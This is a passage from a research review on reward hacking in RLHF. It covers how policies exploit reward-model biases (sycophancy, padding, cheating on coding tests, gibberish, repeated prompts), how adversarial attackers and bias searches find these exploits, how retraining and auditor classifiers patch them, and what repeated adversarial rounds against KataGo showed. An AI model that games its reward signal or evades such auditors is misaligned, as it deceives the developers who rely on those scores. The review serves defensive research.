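| Group | Examples | Likely to appear in ordinary training? |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar features | Padding, definite wording, praise for vigilance | Yes |
| New but easy to describe | Precise uncertainty, unsourced quotations, a favoured model's style | Often, though some start out rare |
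| Confined to some prompts | Lists in how-to guides, triple spaces | Lists yes, triple spaces probably not |
| No readable pattern | Repeated code terms and scraps of languages | Almost certainly not |

Wang and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of how common some of these features would become under optimization. If a feature adds δ points to an answer's reward, the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the feature's odds by e^(δ/β). The next table applies this formula to four features from their search, assuming that each adds the same amount to every answer on its topic. The sampled answers contained no triple spaces, so their starting share of one in a million is made up.

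| Feature | Share before training | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health suggestion | 6.0% | 52% | over 99.9% |
| Praise for vigilance | 33.1% | 46% | 82% |
| Unsourced quotation | 1.6% | 5% | 67% |
| Triple spaces | 0.0001% | 0.0003% | 0.01% |

The judge rated triple spaces lower than any of the other 16 candidates in the final test, but the spaces would do practically no harm at either setting. The mental health suggestion would come to dominate because it is fairly common and well rewarded. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found, for the same reason.

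A policy is even less likely to learn to produce the gibberish. With the shuffled vocabulary, the gibberish beat GPT-5's answers on Skywork-Llama by 26 points on average. Suppose a policy starts out giving each of the gibberish's 2,048 tokens a probability lower than that of an ordinary prose token by a factor of only e (about 2.7). The whole answer is then e^2,048 times rarer than prose of the same length, and the best policy under the penalty would produce it more often than the prose only if β were below about 0.013. Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning would have to get there through partial versions of the gibberish. Those probably score worse than ordinary prose, which already scores well, so the first changes toward gibberish would lower the reward.

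### How much do the searches miss?

Wang and colleagues tested part of their search by planting biases. They rewarded three features (opening with a word like "Sure", using headings and using lists) and checked whether the language model in step 2 would propose them. It often did, even when random noise was much larger than the planted reward. It did worse when nearly all or almost none of the sampled answers had the feature.

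This test doesn't measure what share of biases the full search misses, because it covered only the first round of proposals, with ten attempts per setting and three features that any language model would think of. It does identify a weakness, since the first round has no examples to work from when an exploit hardly ever appears in ordinary answers. Later rounds can still find such an exploit, as they did with triple spaces, but only if some series of variations leads to it.

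The search also can't find biases that the judge shares. The reward model gave higher scores to Python answers ending with "Hope this helps!", but the search discarded this bias because the judge showed no preference either way. If Claude, the judge, overrated some kind of flattery as much as the reward model did, the search would discard that too.

None of these studies plots the number of new biases against the amount of searching, which would show whether there are few left to find. Wang and colleagues came closest by comparing three searches that each used 320 candidates. Five rounds of variation appeared to find more and stronger biases than three rounds, and three appeared to find more than a single large round. They ran each version only once, but the result suggests that a single round leaves many biases undiscovered.

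An easier check would be to run two independent searches and count the biases that both find. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way. If each search found 10 biases and five were the same, the estimated total would be 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. The true number would probably be higher, because some biases are easier to find and both searches would tend to find those. The estimate would also cover only biases that this type of search can reach, so it would leave out the gibberish.

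## Do repeated rounds of attack and retraining run out of exploits?

A single method of attack can run out of exploits quickly. In one experiment on reward models, an attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining. But an attack may miss some exploits, and researchers who trained new attackers or policies against a retrained system have usually found more. In the longest test, a superhuman program for the board game Go was still vulnerable to new versions of the same attack after nine rounds of retraining.

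### Training an attacker

Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack reward models. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two of them: the target, whose score is r₁, and a second model, whose score r₂ serves as a check. Both scores are rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If r₁ is above a threshold, the attacker's reward for an answer is

r₁ − λ × r₂.

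The threshold is the average score the target gives the starting policy's answers to the same prompt. If an answer scores below it, the attacker's reward is r₁ minus a large constant, so the attacker always does better by clearing the threshold. Bukharin and colleagues tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. The made-up scores below show the effect of λ = 10 with a threshold of 0.

| Answer | r₁ | r₂ | Attacker's reward |
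|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.0 | −9 |
| Answer that just repeats the question | 1.0 | −1.5 | 16 |
| Padded answer that both models overrate | 2.0 | 2.0 | −18 |

The attacker learns to write answers that the target scores above average and the second model scores very low. If the two models' scores had equal weight, the attacker could also earn a reward by writing good answers that the target scores higher than the second model does. In a test with a gold reward model, equal weights cut the attack's success rate from 93% to 16%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

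Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models. Four people judged 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which method had produced them. An attack succeeded if the judges and the targeted reward model preferred different answers. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary policies against the same reward models for three times as long as it took to get the best results.

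| Target | Success rate, Adv-RM | Success rate, overtrained policy | Weakness that Adv-RM found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 20% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long answer |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 18% | No punctuation |

The attacker was far better at finding exploits than ordinary training, even when that training went on too long. Some of these exploits also fooled an automated judge. People confirmed 83% of the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, while the judge, a large Llama model, confirmed only 24%.

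The three weaknesses are all different, which suggests that each reward model needs its own patches. Attacks also failed to transfer between the two Nemotron models, partly because of the attack method. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked the 340-billion-parameter model, they used the 70-billion-parameter one as the second model, so the attack favored answers that the smaller model scored low. The failure of attacks on the smaller model to transfer to the larger one is better evidence of separate weaknesses, because the second model in those attacks was an unrelated in-house one.

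### Two rounds of retraining

To patch a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each response the attack produced with one of the starting policy's better answers and labelled the attack's response as worse, which required no human labels. They added about 1,000 such pairs to the ordinary training data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked that one. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. They did this with reward models built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and didn't retrain the three leading models.

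Policies trained against the patched reward models stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual, but their best performance was only slightly higher. The whole process took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

This is encouraging for patching because the correction seems to have carried over to other exploits. Ordinary policies seldom write responses like most of the attacks, yet retraining on the attacks also delayed the decline in ordinary training. Some of the benefit doesn't require an attacker, though. RRM, an earlier method that adds comparisons with answers to unrelated prompts, also made training more stable, but by less.

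Adding far more than 1,000 pairs made the trained policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the reward model overfitted to the attacks because they were too similar. If so, the attacker was producing many examples of a few failure modes, which would help explain why two rounds were enough to stop it.

They trained a new attacker in each round, which is a harder test than replaying old attacks, but they always used the same method. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) points out that they didn't test the patched models against standard attacks, and that researchers rarely check whether adversarial training against one attack protects a language model from others. The gibberish attack would be a natural second test because it needs only the target's scores, but Zhang and colleagues didn't try it on an adversarially trained reward model.

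Testing with only one method of attack can make a rulebook look safer than it is. In their simulated regulations, Liu and colleagues compared loopholes found by reinforcement learning with loopholes found by evolving prompts. On average, both kinds took about the same number of separate patches to close. But when patches accumulated in a shared rulebook over five rounds, the loopholes from reinforcement learning survived much longer.

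### Errors that both reward models share

Adv-RM can also miss exploits that fool both reward models, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. For example, both models overrate the padded answer in the first table, so the attacker gets −18 for it, less than for a good answer. Training therefore steers the attacker away from such exploits. These exploits may well be the most common kind, since preferences for length, confident tone and flattery come partly from human choices, and reward models trained on similar choices are likely to share them.

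This problem had already appeared in earlier work on ensembles, which combine the scores of several reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of a language model from different random seeds and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary comparisons. Their scores differed more on the answers of a policy trained against one of them, especially between models from different pretrained copies. Summaries selected by the average score of five models with different pretraining beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, against 85% for summaries selected by a single reward model.

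But they also found five habits that the ensembles didn't prevent:

- On a dialogue task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, though it was only about 8% in the preference data.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- The same summaries copied much more of the original text.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter.
- Those summaries also left out numbers.

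Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members disagree about borderline cases but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction when answers are far from the training data. The two reward models in Bukharin and colleagues' experiment with a gold model differed only in the order of their training data. This makes them closer to the less varied of the two kinds of ensemble Eisenstein and colleagues tested, so their shared blind spot was probably large.

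A later comparison suggests that it matters in practice. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained policies against reward models patched with Adv-RM and measured three familiar kinds of exploit. They also tested two defences of their own. Both use an "Auditor", a small classifier that estimates from the reward model's activations whether an answer is genuine, and a "Hacker", a policy trained to exploit the reward model while evading the Auditor. One defence retrains the reward model on the Hacker's answers. The other leaves the reward model unchanged and lowers the reward for answers the Auditor rates as unlikely to be genuine. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B.

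| | Before RLHF | No defence | Adv-RM | Retraining on the Hacker's answers | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 47.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Answer length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 198 | 184 | 157 |
| Cheating on coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

Adv-RM prevented about 60% of the rise in sycophancy, 72% of the rise in length and 39% of the rise in cheating, but the policies still found plenty of familiar flaws to exploit. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to biases that both of Adv-RM's reward models learned from the same data. That explanation is plausible, but they were testing a rival's method, and the comparison doesn't rule out other reasons for the gap.

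Their own results also suggest that one defence can cover more than one failure mode. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy cut the average length of answers from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as short as with an Auditor trained on length. It reduced cheating on code only from 61% to 48%. The Auditor stays fixed while the final policy trains, so a longer or different search might still get around it.

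### Searching without a second reward model

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that needs no second reward model. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM first trains a policy on preference data with the winners and losers swapped, so that it tends to write bad answers. At each step of writing, the search considers the policy's most likely next tokens and picks the one that the reward model scores highest, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. A search in the other direction starts from a normal policy and looks for good answers with low scores.

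They ran this search on the 5% of training pairs that the reward model already fitted best, because earlier work had found that such pairs influence training the most. They then added the failures to the training data and trained a new reward model. On HH-RLHF, this increased the data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790.

To test the patched models, a language model altered answers in four ways: adding needless text, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful phrases and misspelling harmful words. On average, the patched models lost less accuracy than the originals when answers were altered, though they did slightly worse with capitals. Patching lowered accuracy on unaltered answers from 63.3% to 62.7% on HH-RLHF and from 68.8% to 67.0% on a second dataset. With 512 test pairs, those drops amount to about three and nine pairs.

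REFORM's test is better than Adv-RM's in one way, because the alterations didn't come from the search that produced the patches. But it is also easier, because nobody optimised the alterations to fool the patched model. Pathmanathan and Huang ran only one round, so we can't tell from their results whether a second search would have found fewer failures. They don't claim the method makes a reward model robust to everything, and they say generating every possible failure could be intractable.

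REFORM can also miss exploits, because it relies on the original labels to tell good answers from bad. If people often preferred flattering answers, a policy trained on the swapped labels would learn to avoid flattery, so the search would be unlikely to produce flattering answers that score too high.

### Retraining on the policy's own answers

Developers can also use the policy as the attacker. They train it, collect new human comparisons of its answers, retrain the reward model and start again. This finds the exploits that the policy learns during training, and the new comparisons can correct them if the labellers notice what is wrong.

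Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of this process with a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 prompts, trained a 70-million-parameter reward model, and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and fell below zero once the policy was more than about 200 nats from its starting point, far beyond the 10 nats of best-of-60,000 selection. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at that distance.

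Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best, consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that more data helps. But reward models trained on just the latest comparisons also did much better in the fourth round than in the first, with no more data. The improvement must therefore have come partly from collecting comparisons on the answers of an already optimised policy.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried. Four rounds are too few to tell whether the remaining overoptimisation would disappear or level off. In every round, the reward model's scores began to diverge from the gold model's once the policy had moved far enough. The models were very small by current standards, and a gold model can't reproduce the cases where people are fooled.

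The results also show that repairing the reward model doesn't automatically repair the policy. Wolf and colleagues got the best results by restarting the policy from its original state each round. When they instead continued training the previous round's policy, it overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with its average gold score staying at or below zero in the third and fourth.

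In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and reward model retrained together can also settle on errors they share. They recommend checking the process against preferences from outside it, or using strong adversarial competition.

Repairs can also shrink the advantage exploits have over honest answers without eliminating the exploits. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a loop that repairs rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for grading answers. After the first patch, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%), and a second round patched those. The honest answer outscored the exploit on 0.1% of tasks before the repairs and 33% afterwards. Exploits still scored at least as high as honest answers on about two-thirds of tasks, but their average lead fell from 0.43 to 0.01 on a normalised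 scale.

These patches were criteria for individual tasks, so the result provides little evidence about how far a correction to a neural network would generalize. It does show why counting exploits can be misleading. By count, the first round of patches mostly failed, but a policy had much less to gain from the exploits that remained.

### Nine rounds of Go

Go provides a longer test. Two players take turns placing stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human, but in 2022 researchers trained an attacker that beat it 97% of the time. The attacker lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. People can easily understand and avoid this "cyclic attack", and the attacker loses to amateurs.

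*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defenses against the cyclic attack. KataGo's developer had already begun the first, which started a small share of the program's training games from positions that featured the attack. In the second, the researchers alternately retrained the program and the attacker for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often attackers won. "Visits" measure how much the program searches before each move, and KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

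| Defence | Attacker | Visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (KataGo, 2022) | Original cyclic attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Cyclic positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Cyclic positions (KataGo, December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| More positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Cyclic attack with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Attacker from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
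| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In each of the nine rounds, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It quickly learned to beat that attacker more than 95% of the time with moderate search, and kept beating the earlier ones. Then the researchers trained the attacker further against the improved program. The ninth attacker still won 42% of its games when the program searched very deeply, though it had used only 26% as much training compute as the program.

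The "new attacker" in the table is a better test of whether the defence generalises. Tseng and colleagues started it from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned the cyclic strategy, and gave it no access to the programs from the intermediate rounds. With less than 5% of the compute used to train the program, it learned a new form of the cyclic attack and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. But it won only 4% at 4,096 visits, where the original attack had beaten the undefended program almost every time. So the nine rounds made the program harder to beat only when it searched more deeply.

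A failed attack can wrongly suggest that the defence worked. In the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds, the attacker did fairly badly against the program it was trained to beat, but the ninth attacker beat all the earlier programs, including those three. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had got stuck during training. The same could have happened to Adv-RM's attacker after its second round.

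Nearly all the successful attacks were versions of one trick involving a ring of stones. They varied in the ring's size and position and in the stones inside it, but these differences hardly matter to a human player. The exception was the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. That attack worked much less well when KataGo searched more deeply.

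So the Go results show that a single kind of exploit can require many patches if the network doesn't learn what its versions have in common. They don't show an endless supply of new kinds. KataGo had to learn to avoid the versions almost one at a time, whereas a person can learn to avoid them all from one explanation. Mistake bounds such as the perceptron's can't be relied on here, because they assume that the network's features already separate good cases from bad ones by a reasonable margin.

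### What carries over to reward models

In both settings, reinforcement learning searches for weaknesses in a frozen neural network, and developers retrain the network on what the search finds. Defending against a known attack is also much easier in both settings than defending against a new one.

Go is an easier case than reward modelling. The result of a game shows whether an attack worked, so every new training example has a correct label. There is no such test for most open-ended answers. KataGo also plays much better than people, whereas reward models often disagree with people even about ordinary answers. If repeated retraining fails even in Go, there is less reason to expect it to remove every exploit from a reward model.

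Other differences favour the developer of a reward model. A Go attacker can play any legal move and is trained only to win. A policy in RLHF starts out writing sensible answers, a KL penalty often keeps it close to them, and the developer decides when to stop training. One blunder can lose a game of Go, but a reward model that slightly overrates a few answers may do little harm. Wolf and colleagues' experiment is closer to how developers use reward models, and its results were better. Tseng and colleagues also suspect that KataGo's weakness comes from training mostly against itself, which reward models don't do.

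For Go, they suggest using training methods that expose the program to a wider range of opponents, or collecting many more attacks, since defending against any fixed attack took little compute. More recent work on language models has taken a similar direction. Beigi and colleagues, for example, store the Hacker's past answers so that the Auditor doesn't forget old exploits while it learns new ones. The main obstacle is the difficulty of finding attacks. In the nine rounds of Go, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defences, and an attacker for reward models also needs some way to tell which of its high-scoring answers are bad.
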